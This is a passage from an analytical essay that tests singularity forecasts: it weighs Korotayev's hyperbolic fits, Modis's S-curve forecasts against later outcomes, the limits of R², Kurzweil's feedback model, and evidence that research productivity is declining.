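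### Hyperbolas that reach infinity in the 2020s

Panov, a physicist, took a different approach in 2003. He divided one year by the wait for the next milestone, which gives a rate of milestones per year, and plotted the rate against calendar time. This is the same quantity as Modis's change with I set to 1. Korotayev applied the method to both men's lists in 2018 and fitted the hyperbola

y = C / (T − t),

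where y is the rate in year t and T is the year in which it becomes infinite. For Modis's list he found C = 2.05 and T = 2029, with an R² of 0.9989. For Panov's he found C = 1.89 and T = 2027, with an R² of 0.9991.

Korotayev criticises Kurzweil for calling this acceleration exponential when it is hyperbolic. In fact both descriptions are correct, on different axes. Suppose each wait is a fixed fraction r of the one before. Change then grows exponentially from one milestone to the next, as in Modis's first fit. But the time left until T is the sum of all the remaining waits,

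Δt + rΔt + r²Δt + … = Δt / (1 − r),

so the rate 1/Δt equals 1/(1 − r) divided by the time left, which is Korotayev's hyperbola with C = 1/(1 − r). Modis's exponential has r = 0.47 and therefore C = 1.9, close to both of Korotayev's values. So the milestones, if the pattern continued, would lead to infinite change at a definite date, which Kurzweil does not claim and his computing curves do not imply.

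The fit's R² of 0.999 is almost no support for 2029 in particular. The rates on Modis's list span eight powers of ten, and R² is high almost entirely because the curve follows them across that range. Moving the date T by a few decades makes no visible difference to the fit at a milestone a million years old. The fitted date depends on the last few gaps, which have little effect on R². When the hyperbola is refitted to the same 26 gaps, R² is still 0.999 with T fixed at 2045 and 0.998 with T fixed at 2100.

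The two lists happen to be very similar at this point. Both have a milestone at 1950 and the next in the 1990s. Modis's 1990s milestone is the Internet and the human genome, and Panov's is the collapse of the communist bloc and the globalisation of information. This similarity largely explains why the two dates are only two years apart. The date also depends on the choice of fit. *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, a set of slides by Korotayev (2017), gives 2004 as the date from Panov's own calculation, 23 years earlier than the refit.

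Korotayev finds further support in von Foerster's population hyperbola, which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. He gets an R² of 0.996 for the years 1000 to 1970. But the comparison is also a reason for caution, because population stopped following that curve in the 1970s. For 2020, his version of the formula gives 31 billion people, about four times the actual number.

Korotayev doesn't expect the rate of milestones to become infinite either. He interprets T as an inflection point, after which global development slows down, which puts him closer to Modis than to Kurzweil. But a hyperbola has no inflection point, so the slowdown is his interpretation, based partly on the link he sees between technology and population. This interpretation makes the date harder to test. He republished the analysis as Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*. In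 an interview with IQ.HSE, his university's research magazine, he said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the world was now decelerating. He expected another wave of acceleration from 2030 and a further singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years.

### Why similar lists give different dates

The astronomer Gerald Hawkins had made a forecast of this kind long before, in *Mindsteps to the Cosmos* (1983). His "mindsteps" are irreversible changes in how people see the world, brought about by inventions such as imagery, writing, mathematics and printing. He calculated that the next three would come in 2021, 2045 and 2051, and that the series would reach its limit in 2053.

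The same arithmetic gives his date and the earlier ones. If the last wait was g years and each wait is q times shorter than the one before, the limit falls g/(q − 1) years after the latest milestone. Hawkins's dates imply q = 4, which puts the mindstep before 2021 at about 1925. That is a wait of 96 years, so the limit falls 96/3 = 32 years after 2021, in 2053. Modis's exponential has q = 2.1 and implies a 29-year wait before 1995, which puts the limit in 2021. The wait on his list is actually 45 years, which would put the limit in 2036.

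Two choices therefore account for most of the disagreement. The first is how finely the author divides recent history, since a list with few, widely spaced entries gives a later limit. The second is how to interpret a recent gap between milestones that is longer than the pattern predicts. A forecaster who fits a hyperbola treats the gap as scatter around a continuing acceleration, while one who fits a bell curve can treat it as the start of a slowdown. One or two such gaps are too few to show which is right.

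### Modis after the arrival of AI

Modis kept his logistic forecast in an update published in 2020. In the 2022 paper, Modis tried to give it a basis in physics. He defined entropy S as a system's information content, and complexity C as its capacity to incorporate information at a given time, so that

C = dS/dt.

Cream poured into coffee illustrates the idea. The cup is easy to describe before mixing, when the cream is on top, and after mixing, when the liquid is uniform. In between, the swirls make it complex. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must rise and then fall in a bell curve.

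This is a reason to expect complexity to peak at some time, but it doesn't show that complexity is peaking now. Modis gets the date from the 28 milestones. His physical argument, if anything, points to a much later date. He places maximum entropy at the end of the universe, after the black holes have evaporated, and a black hole with the mass of the Sun would take about 10^67 years to evaporate. The universe is less than 15 billion years old, so it is nowhere near halfway to maximum entropy. The argument also concerns closed systems, while he describes the world covered by the milestones as an open system.

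Modis then switched to the shorter list of human milestones that ends with AI. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he rates AI as comparable in importance to the Internet. He now expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052, and it should add less complexity than AI but more than nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor combined. In his 2026 paper, he suggests it will bring together bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

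If AI is dated to 2023, it came 14 years later than his original exponential predicted and ten years earlier than his original logistic predicted. The logistic was closer, but its error favors Kurzweil's view. The 28 years from the Internet to AI are the shortest interval on the new list, so by the formula, change was still increasing. The new fit has an R² of 0.980 and peaks at milestone 13.7, between the Internet at 13 and AI at 14. This puts the peak at about 2015, some twenty years later than before. As in the old fit, the curve declines only where it extends beyond the data.

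Modis also forecasts that AI's impact will exceed the Internet's. Under his formula, this means only that he expects the next milestone to come slightly sooner after AI than after the Internet, in 27 years instead of 28. If he recognised another milestone in 2030, AI would count as having brought four times as much change as the Internet, or half as much if the next milestone didn't come until 2080.

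## Exponential growth or S-curves

Modis fitted a bell curve to the milestones because he believes that everything that grows follows an S-curve. In 2006 he stated this as a law of nature, arguing that no real process follows a pure exponential and that even an explosion has a beginning, a maturity and an end. If he is right, the only open question is where each of Kurzweil's exponentials levels off. Transistor counts, Internet use and population test this belief better than milestones do, because nobody has to judge what counts as a milestone.

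### The logistic law

With X for the growth achieved so far, M for the ceiling and a for the steepness, the rule behind the S-curve is

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M).

The bracket is close to 1 while X is small, so growth looks exponential at first. The bracket shrinks to zero as X approaches M. The increase per period is largest at the midpoint, where X is half of M.

Modis gives an example of an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint at time 50 and a rate of 0.1. Its formula is 100/(1 + e^(−0.1(t − 50))), and early on it resembles the exponential 100e^(0.1(t − 50)). At time 30, the S-curve is at 11.9 and the exponential is at 13.5. At time 50, the S-curve is at 50 and the exponential is at 100. At time 70, the S-curve is at 88 and the exponential is at 739.

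Modis also tabulates how far the exponential exceeds the S-curve at each stage. If d is the gap as a share of the S-curve's value, and p is the S-curve's value as a share of its ceiling, then p = d/(1 + d). At time 30, d is 13.5 percent and p is 11.9 percent. He thinks nobody could still confuse the two curves once the gap reaches 15 percent, when the S-curve is at 13 percent of its ceiling.

The formula gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. If good data show no bend, growth has probably reached less than 13 percent of its ceiling, so the ceiling is at least 7.7 times the present level. It could equally be ten times the present level or a billion times.

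In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) also requires that the law be applied to something that can multiply and that competes for a limited resource. Internet users roughly qualify, since they attract other users and the number of people is finite. It is harder to say what multiplies or competes in the case of calculations per dollar. Modis also accepts that a process is logistic if its data closely follow a large section of an S-curve, but nobody can use that argument for a trend that still looks exponential.

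### Can the "knee" show where the ceiling is?

Modis agrees that the position of an exponential's knee depends on the scale of the graph, but he uses the knee anyway. Kurzweil claims that many technologies are now approaching the knee, so Modis compares the level at the knee with the final ceiling in older growth processes and applies the ratio to Kurzweil's trends.

In 2006 Modis used three cases to estimate how high the ceiling of an S-curve is relative to its knee. World population was 2.5 billion in 1950, which is 28 percent of an expected ceiling of 9 billion. If the population explosion instead began in the seventeenth century, with 700 million people, the knee was at 8 percent. He put the knee for cumulative US oil production at 10 percent. For transistors, he relied on Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who expected at least five more generations of chips. Five doublings make a factor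 of 32, so the current level was about 3 percent of the ceiling. Modis concluded that the ceiling is less than 30 times as high as the knee, and he rounded this up to "less than 100".

By 2012, Modis had moved the knee for oil, although the early history of American oil had not changed since 2006. He now put it at 7 percent of the ceiling, in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. Moore expected only three more generations, which put transistors at 12.5 percent. The ceiling was therefore 7 to 14 times as high as the knee. A 2011 abstract by Modis gives 7 to 10 times.

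His limit on computing comes from the 2006 factor. He extends Kurzweil's graph of supercomputer power to 2045, which he takes as the knee of the curve, and gets 6 × 10^23 calculations per second. Since power can then grow less than a hundredfold, he concludes that computers will never exceed 10^25, far below the 10^50 or more that Kurzweil eventually expects. But a hundred times 6 × 10^23 is 6 × 10^25, and even a factor of 30 gives 1.8 × 10^25. Only the smaller factors he proposed later keep the total below 10^25.

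The choice of 2045 matters far more than this slip. When Modis discusses milestones in the same essay, he puts the knee at the present, as Kurzweil does. The fastest supercomputer of 2006, IBM's Blue Gene/L, performed about 2.8 × 10^14 calculations per second. A knee in that year would have capped supercomputers at 2.8 × 10^16. China's Tianhe-2 passed that level in 2013, and by 2024 the American El Capitan had reached 1.7 × 10^18.

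In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil treats the knee as the level at which a technology begins to matter to most people, which doesn't depend on the graph. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three doublings took the network from 10 million nodes to 80 million and changed the world. This definition is sensible, but forecasters can't use it to estimate the ceiling, because the level at which a network becomes useful has no fixed relation to the level at which it stops growing.

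Modis tries to supply the relation with an analogy to infant mortality. A tree seedling below a tenth of its final height is vulnerable to rabbits, and he argues that a growth process below a tenth of its ceiling can't have a serious impact on society. Only this part of his argument rules out a very high ceiling, and his own examples contradict it. He cites a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support 10^12 people, and adds that if this is correct, the population will eventually reach that number. Seven billion people would then be less than 1 percent of the ceiling, yet they have had a serious impact. His list of milestones also includes the Internet, dated to 1995, when roughly one person in a hundred was online.

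Even if the limit of 10^25 is correct, a singularity could still occur before computation reached it. The limit is 500 million times Kurzweil's estimate of the human brain's capacity. In a comment printed with Modis's chapter, Vinge wrote that the critical question is what level of computation and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach that level.

### What R² can and cannot show

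Kurzweil prints R² values on his exponential fits, and Modis objects that a high value doesn't make the exponential the right curve. He illustrates this with a steep straight line and a nearly flat one, which correlate perfectly although one is a terrible description of the other. The example is poor because a nearly flat line drawn through steep data would have a very low R². For a fitted curve, R² equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of its squared errors to the total squared variation in the data.

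His conclusion is still correct, as his own S-curve shows. Suppose someone measures the curve without error at times 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and fits an exponential by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the values. The R² is 0.994, even though the data run to the S-curve's midpoint. At time 100, the fitted exponential reaches about 4,700, while the S-curve is at 99.

Simulations confirm that the problem is general. In *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, Spiess and Neumeyer (2010) generated thousands of data sets from one known S-shaped curve, added noise, and fitted nine S-shaped formulas to each. R² hardly ever fell below 0.99 for any of them. In one comparison, a more discriminating test favoured the true formula over a wrong one by sixteen orders of magnitude, but R² differed only in the fourth decimal place.

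Modis recommends chi-square instead, which divides each error by the data point's uncertainty before squaring it. The simulations give little reason to prefer it for choosing between similar curves. With moderate noise, Spiess and Neumeyer picked the true formula 48 percent of the time using an R² adjusted for the number of parameters, and 29 percent of the time using a version of chi-square. They picked it more than 80 percent of the time using two criteria that penalise extra parameters more heavily.

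Chi-square also raises a problem for Modis's best example, the output of the US economy. His S-curve has a chi-square of 1,112 and his exponential 3,250. Lower is better, so he calls the S-curve three times better. But for a good fit, chi-square should be about equal to the number of data points, and he had just over 80 if he used one point a year since 1929, when the official series begins. Either he assumed errors that were much too small, or neither curve describes the economy well.

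### Dividing one S-curve by another

The other technical criticism, from Modis, is that Kurzweil gets double exponentials only when he divides by price, as in calculations per second per $1,000. Processor performance rises along one S-curve and cost falls along another. Their quotient need not be a double exponential, and can even grow more slowly than a plain exponential.

The algebra supports him on this. Let performance P rise towards a ceiling M at an initial rate a, and let cost C fall from a starting level K at a final rate b. The percentage growth rate of P/C is

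a(1 − P/M) + b(1 − C/K).

The first term falls from a to zero as performance saturates, and the second rises from zero to b as the price collapses. If the price collapses while performance is still rising fast, the total rises for a time, and the graph bends upward on a logarithmic scale as Kurzweil's does. But the total can never exceed a + b, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential has no limit.

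Separate trends in performance and cost can easily produce a fall in doubling time like the one in Kurzweil's figures for the twentieth century, from three years to one. Suppose performance doubles every three years, while cost is flat at first but later comes to halve every eighteen months. Price-performance then doubles every three years at first and approaches one doubling a year while both trends continue. Such a curve would fit the historical data about as well as a double exponential, but it would give no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, and in Kurzweil's later figures the doubling time does not keep shrinking.

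The same formula gives less support to Modis's broader claim. A cost that falls along an S-curve towards zero keeps falling by the same percentage each year, so even after performance has levelled off, price-performance keeps growing exponentially at rate b forever, although performance and cost both follow S-curves. Price-performance levels off only if cost has a floor above zero. A floor is likely, since materials and electricity are never free, but the law of logistic growth doesn't imply one.

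### Do successive S-curves add up to another S-curve?

In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complains that his book already made the point about S-curves in almost the same language. He says the law of accelerating returns is about measures that span several technologies, as price-performance spans the five methods of computing. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes through the 1950s until that approach reached its limits and transistors took over. In an earlier exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil said that as people add more machines to his graph, a cascade of S-curves appears, one for each technology.

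Kurzweil therefore dismisses most of Modis's examples. He argues that the number of Internet users is the wrong measure, because the number of people doing anything must eventually level off, and that the right one is bits per dollar. He also objects that transistors per chip belong to a single technology, and that car accidents, AIDS cases and GDP are not information technology. These objections are fair except the one about GDP, because Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a graph of US GDP as an exponential, and Modis was answering it.

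Modis replies that the cascade is part of a larger S-curve. Scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the waves together form one large S-curve that levelled off. Kurzweil accepts that computing has a final ceiling too, but he thinks physics allows it to improve trillions of times over before then. They therefore agree that a larger curve exists but disagree about how far along it computing is. The elements and the railways can't settle this, because each had an obvious limit of its own.

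Modis also maintains that growth slows between one S-curve and the next. He found that S-curves follow one another most smoothly when the new one has reached 3 percent of its ceiling by the time the old one is at about 90 percent. If both curves rise by the same amount, growth does slow, because the old process has nearly stopped and the new one has hardly begun. But in computing, by Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth century, price-performance rose by a factor of about 10^14 across five technologies, or nearly a thousandfold for each. At 3 percent of a ceiling a thousand times higher, the new technology is already 30 times better than the old one will ever be. A series of S-curves like this needn't slow down at any point, as long as each successor arrives in time.

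Modis measures how long the smaller curves last to find the position on the larger one. In his model, the smaller curves are short at the beginning, longest in the middle and short again at the end. If product generations have shortened to 30 percent of the length of the longest one, the whole process is 87 percent complete. He suggests that a worker loading computers onto trucks could work this out from how often the names on the boxes change.

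But generations of that length also occur when the process is only 13 percent complete, so a forecaster has to know that the longest generation is already past. Modis got this wrong in the example he chose for the method. He took Windows XP, which Microsoft sold for just over five years before releasing Vista, to be the longest-lived version of Windows. He concluded that Windows was between 69 and 80 percent exhausted and would come to an end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 then lasted more than six years, from 2015 to 2021, so by his own method Windows had not yet reached the middle of its curve when he wrote.

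### How the S-curve forecasts turned out

Modis published enough numbers for others to check his forecasts. The table compares the main forecasts with later figures from the International Telecommunication Union (Internet use), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (US output) and the United Nations (population).

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| US Internet use has levelled off at 72% of the population | Above 90% |
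| EU Internet use stays close to 67% | Above 90% |
| Internet use elsewhere rises from 18% to a ceiling of 33% | Above 60% |
| US output grows ever more slowly from 2013 | 2.4% a year in 2012–2024, against 1.8% in 2000–2012 |
| Transistors per chip rise less than eightfold after 2012 and stop by the late 2020s | About fifteenfold by 2024 on comparable chips |
| World population stops at 9 billion | 8.2 billion in 2024, with a projected peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s |
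| AIDS levels off at 2.3% of US deaths | It did, in the mid-1990s, by Modis's account |

Modis's Internet forecast looked reasonable when he first made it. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) found that 68 percent of Americans, 45 percent of Europeans and 8 percent of people elsewhere were online, with growth slowing everywhere. He declared the boom over and did not expect significant growth in the rest of the world for a couple of decades. *Ipsos Global Internet Growth Slowed in 2005* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2006) reported a market survey that also showed a slowdown, with the online population growing by 5 percent in 2005, down from 20 percent in 2004.

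The Internet boom had continued through the end of 2012. Asymco's *on the future of the internet and everything* (2014) reports that 81 percent of Americans and 35 percent of the world, or 2.5 billion people, were then online. Even if everyone in the EU was online, at least 27 percent of people outside the EU and the United States were too, more than three times the share Modis had found in 2005. The same post shows that Internet use followed a roughly logistic path in nearly every country, and that countries differed mainly in when they started. Modis was right that growth would follow an S-curve, but he mistook a pause between the early countries' growth and the late ones' for the end of growth.

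His forecast for the economy has also failed so far. On an S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls from the start, and the yearly increase in dollars shrinks after the midpoint. He placed the midpoint at about 2013, but the yearly increases have grown since then. He was right that one exponential can't describe the whole period, since output grew by about 3.5 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century, but growth at a slower constant rate is still exponential.

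Modis constrained his transistor curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, based on what Moore and others expected, so the date was an assumption rather than a result of the fit. The level of the ceiling was a forecast. The latest point on his graph was Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors, so fewer than three more doublings would put the ceiling below 25 billion. But in 2022, Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion transistors on a single chip.

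Comparing similar products gives a fairer idea of the pace. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012, and each of the two chips in its 2024 Blackwell processor has 104 billion. That is almost four doublings in twelve years, or one about every three years, and part of the gain came from making the chips bigger. Counting the two joined chips as one device with 208 billion transistors shortens the doubling time to two and a half years. Growth has therefore slowed from the usual Moore's law rate of a doubling every two years, but the number of transistors has not levelled off. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019, which was too early.

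Some of Modis's most confident examples have fared worse. His showpiece was American oil production, whose cumulative total had followed an S-curve for more than a century. On such a curve, yearly production must decline for good after the midpoint. Production did fall after peaking in 1970, but drillers then learned to fracture shale, and by 2018 the country was producing more crude oil per year than ever before. Modis also fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's revenue and another to its cumulative revenue. He preferred the second, which implied that the company's niche might be half full in 2007 and that its revenue would soon shrink. Microsoft's annual revenue has since grown from $51 billion to more than $280 billion. Modis had made an exception for a major change in the company, and its move into cloud computing might qualify. But a forecast that assumes no major change is of little use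 in an argument about whether major changes will continue.

The AIDS forecast is a genuine success. Modis fitted the curve to data up to 1988, when others were predicting catastrophe, and deaths in the following years stayed close to it. His forecast for population is at least defensible, because the UN's projected peak is only 14 percent above it. Both concern numbers of people, as the law requires, and in both cases growth had already begun to slow, or soon did. (The AIDS data are shakier than his graph suggests. When he updated them ten years later, he found that some of the old values had been revised by as much as 80 percent.)

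Modis doesn't always count a departure from his curve as an error. In 1988 he drew a graph predicting how the world's energy use would be divided among wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power. Twenty years later, people were burning far more coal than he had predicted. He described the gap between actual coal use and its "naturally declining trajectory" as a source of pressure on the system, which environmentalists would probably express. This treats the curve as the true state of affairs and the data as a temporary disturbance, which makes it hard for a forecaster to discover that he has fitted the wrong curve.

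### One population, three ceilings

Modis fitted an S-curve to world population data from 1900 onward, and it levels off at about 9 billion. When he fitted a second curve to the whole period from the year 0 to 2000, he reported a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people by the year 2700, with the curve 23 percent complete.

The 23 percent and the 1.75 trillion ceiling contradict each other. Twenty-three percent of 1.75 trillion is about 400 billion people, but the population in 2000 was 6.1 billion, or 0.35 percent of the printed ceiling. If the 23 percent is correct, the ceiling should be about 26 billion. Modis seems to mean 1.75 trillion, since he calls the conclusion absurd at first glance and defends it with Marchetti's figure of 10^12. The 23 percent also conflicts with his remark that the data look exponential, because his own table shows that an exponential would be 30 percent above the S-curve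 at that point.

He gives the larger ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75 percent at 90 percent confidence, or a range of roughly 440 billion to 3.1 trillion. Even the lower end is almost fifty times the ceiling from the first fit. He suggests that both could be right if further S-curves follow the present one. But this concedes Kurzweil's point, because if another S-curve can start after the current one ends, fitting the current one doesn't reveal the final ceiling.

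### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The trouble comes from the equation for an S-curve, which is almost exactly Me^(−at₀) × e^(at) long before the midpoint t₀. The ceiling M and the midpoint appear only in the combination Me^(−at₀), so doubling the ceiling barely changes the early curve if the midpoint moves later by the right amount. The table shows Modis's example beside two S-curves built this way.

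| Ceiling | Midpoint | t = 0 | t = 20 | t = 30 | t = 50 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 11.9 | 50 | 99 |
| 200 | 56.9 | 0.67 | 4.9 | 12.7 | 67 | 197 |
| 1,000 | 73.0 | 0.67 | 5.0 | 13.4 | 91 | 937 |

At time 20 the three curves differ by less than 5 percent, even though one has a ceiling ten times as high as another's. That difference is smaller than the error in most historical data. By time 50 the curves are easy to tell apart, but the lowest has already reached its midpoint.

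In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 fits on simulated data to measure how uncertain the estimates are. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10 percent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 percent of the true one, with 90 percent confidence. This accuracy is good but comes late, because a process halfway through its S-curve is about to slow down visibly anyway. Forecasters also can't be sure that a process has reached the halfway point without knowing the ceiling.

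S-curve forecasts also tend to be too low. After fitting between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves in 22 years, Modis warned that every fitting program is biased towards a ceiling that is too low and reached too early. He compensates by weighting the data in several ways and keeping the highest result. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18 percent too low ten years later. He calls this bad luck, within the expected error, and he may be right. But the forecasts for Internet use, transistors, oil and Microsoft were also too low, some by far more than the rule of thumb allows.

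Part of the reason is that the simulated data came from a single S-curve. The 20 percent therefore covers measurement error but not the chance that a new S-curve will start. According to Modis's fit, Internet use in the United States was nearly complete. The ceiling should therefore have been very well determined, but the fitted ceiling was about twenty percentage points too low.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with better data. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, conclude that nobody can calculate an epidemic's turning point with certainty before it arrives, and that forecasters should offer only probabilities. In a study of Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, the estimate of the outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. During the first wave of COVID-19, *Estimation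 of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* used a relative of the logistic curve to project a final total of 1,760,569 cases in the United States, while warning that early predictions are often misleading. By the end of 2022 the country had reported more than 100 million cases, after later waves brought new rises that the first wave gave no sign of.

The dispute has now moved to AI itself. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans, and it found that this length was growing exponentially. In reply, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data to estimate the inflection point. It proposes that the basic abilities of language models had levelled off, and that the introduction of reasoning, in which a model works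 through intermediate steps, then kept the overall trend rising for a while. This explanation, a cascade of two S-curves, may well be correct. But the fit has three adjustable numbers and few data points, and the inflection point is the quantity that such data determine least reliably. The explanation is more persuasive than the fitted curve because researchers can check separately whether each source of improvement is running out.

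## What keeps a trend going

A growth curve continues only as long as its causes do. Most people who extrapolate trends leave out the causes, but Kurzweil names one, a feedback loop between computers and the knowledge of how to build them. He puts it into equations, so other people can test his explanation as well as his curve.

### Computers that help to design computers

In the feedback model that Kurzweil set out in 2001, engineers use today's computers to design the next ones, so W, the knowledge of how to build computers, grows with the amount of computing people do. If N is what people spend on computing, the model comes down to

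dW/dt = kNW.

Knowledge and the computing power a dollar buys therefore both grow at the percentage rate kN. Their growth is exponential if spending is constant and double exponential if spending itself rises exponentially.

The loop produces either result only if returns are constant, meaning that a given amount of spending raises knowledge by the same percentage whether people know a little or a lot. Kurzweil thinks it conservative to assume that computing power is proportional to knowledge, since independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better way of wiring a chip and a better processor design each improve speed by their own factor. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec made the stronger assumption that computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, and got infinite growth at a finite date. But he added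 that much new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and that searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. The true relation could therefore be weaker than Kurzweil's as easily as stronger.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to Kurzweil's book, also considers models in which knowledge (W) grows at a rate proportional to W^a. Any a above 1 leads to infinite knowledge at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects these models because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data match a double exponential. He then derives a double exponential a second time, without any rise in spending, by adding a network effect like the one that makes the Internet more useful as it grows. Because more than one mechanism yields the same curve, and Kurzweil chose between mechanisms by looking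 at the curve, the fit is no evidence for the one he chose.

Spending provides an independent check on the model, and the model fails it. If the growth rate is kN, it must rise by the same factor as spending. Kurzweil's formula has the growth rate rising 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. His appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year, which would imply roughly $300 billion a year in 1900, far too much for the few firms then selling tabulators and adding machines. If the true figure for 1900 was $1 billion, which is probably generous, spending rose a thousandfold and the doubling time should have fallen from four years to a day and a half. By his formula it fell only to 1.2 years, so returns to spending must have diminished enormously.

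### The idea equation

Economists have a way of measuring such diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

Research productivity here means the percentage improvement per researcher per year. In Kurzweil's model the equivalent quantity is the constant k. A more general version lets it fall as technology advances:

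growth rate = αS / A^β,

where A is the level of the technology, S the number of researchers and β a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, returns are constant, as Kurzweil assumes. If β is above zero, steady growth requires S to rise in step with A^β. And since A is growing exponentially, so must the number of researchers.

Moore's law is a good case for measuring this because the density of transistors on chips doubled at a nearly constant rate, about every two years, from the early 1970s to 2014. To measure the input, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by chip companies and their equipment makers, then divided the total by the wage of a highly skilled worker to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. They found that a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear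 we might be running out of ideas* (2017), reporting on the working paper, says research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year, which halves it every ten years.

These figures imply a β of about 0.19, so each doubling of density takes 14 percent more researchers than the one before. The table applies this to a steady two-year doubling, assuming that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The last column shows the equation's results for an industry that never added researchers.

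| Year | Density (1971 = 1) | Researchers needed (1971 = 1) | Density with 1971 staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1981 | 32 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 1991 | 1,024 | 3.8 | 81 |
| 2001 | 32,768 | 7.5 | 297 |
| 2011 | 1.05 million | 14.7 | 837 |
| 2014 | 3 million | 18 | 1,100 |

With a fixed research staff, chips would still have improved about 1,100-fold, but the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to nearly eight. If returns to research had stayed constant, the 18-fold rise in effort would have cut the doubling time to about six weeks. Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth comes from large increases in research effort that offset its declining productivity.

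The figure of 18 is imprecise. Chip companies spend research money on designing products as well as on shrinking transistors, so the total depends on whose budgets one includes. But even if the figure is off by a factor of two or three, research effort still rose a lot. The pattern also appears outside chips and outside America. Bloom and colleagues found it in crop yields, medicine and company data. A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund (2020), cited by the science and economics blog Nintil, found it among firms in China and Germany.

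Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* raises a more basic objection about the choice of unit. By its count, chips had become 32 million times as dense as in 1970, and an early draft of the study put the rise in researchers at 25-fold. Going from 32 million to 64 million is a much larger step than going from one to two, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Measured in absolute gains, each researcher achieves far more than before. This is correct, but it doesn't help Kurzweil, because his forecast is about doublings and *Must-Read* ends by questioning whether exponential growth should be the default assumption.

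This kind of trend lasts as long as research effort keeps growing. Another 43 years at the same pace would take 324 times as many researchers as in 1971, but the overall workforce grows by perhaps 1 percent a year. Money and people will run short unless machines take over the research.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument without equations in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They think that human-level AI requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition, and that what they call the complexity brake slows progress towards it. The more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that understanding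 the neural structure of the brain is "getting harder as we learn more".

They also dispute that science advances on a schedule. In passages reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe progress in neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research as irregular, with long stretches of laboratory work and unpredictable insights. Occasionally a new theory makes researchers reconsider what they thought was settled. Nobody can set a date for a theory of memory the way a chip company can for its next transistor size.

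Kurzweil (2011) replied the following week in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in the book whose title Allen had parodied. He answered the charge that his law isn't a law of physics by arguing that the laws of thermodynamics also emerge from many unpredictable events. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the pressure of the gas is predictable. He argued that the combined effect of many inventions is predictable in the same way, even though individual inventions are not.

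The comparison with the gas laws describes the smoothness of the computing data well. But physicists trust those laws beyond the range of their data because they can derive the laws from the behaviour of molecules. Kurzweil derives his trend from a feedback model whose key assumption doesn't match what people spent.

The Human Genome Project gives Kurzweil a better answer. According to the 2001 essay, critics calculated when the project began that it would take thousands of years at the existing speed of sequencing. It finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because sequencing sped up exponentially. Neuroscientists may well be in the same position with brain scanning. But sequencing is a measurement task that engineers could automate, and the complexity brake concerns the work of understanding the measurements. When biologists had the whole genome, they were still far from knowing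 what most of it does.

Allen and Greaves give examples but no measurements. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out their argument step by step and finds too little support in their article to evaluate it. The idea equation fills part of this gap by expressing the complexity brake as a β above zero. It also accounts for research effort, which the brake metaphor leaves out. The chip industry kept up its pace for four decades, despite a β above zero, by increasing its research effort.

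### Fewer discoveries per head?

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, made a more drastic argument in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), that innovation has been declining since the nineteenth century. He counted more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology by period, then divided each count by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and has fallen since. He found a similar pattern in American patents per person, which peaked in 1915.

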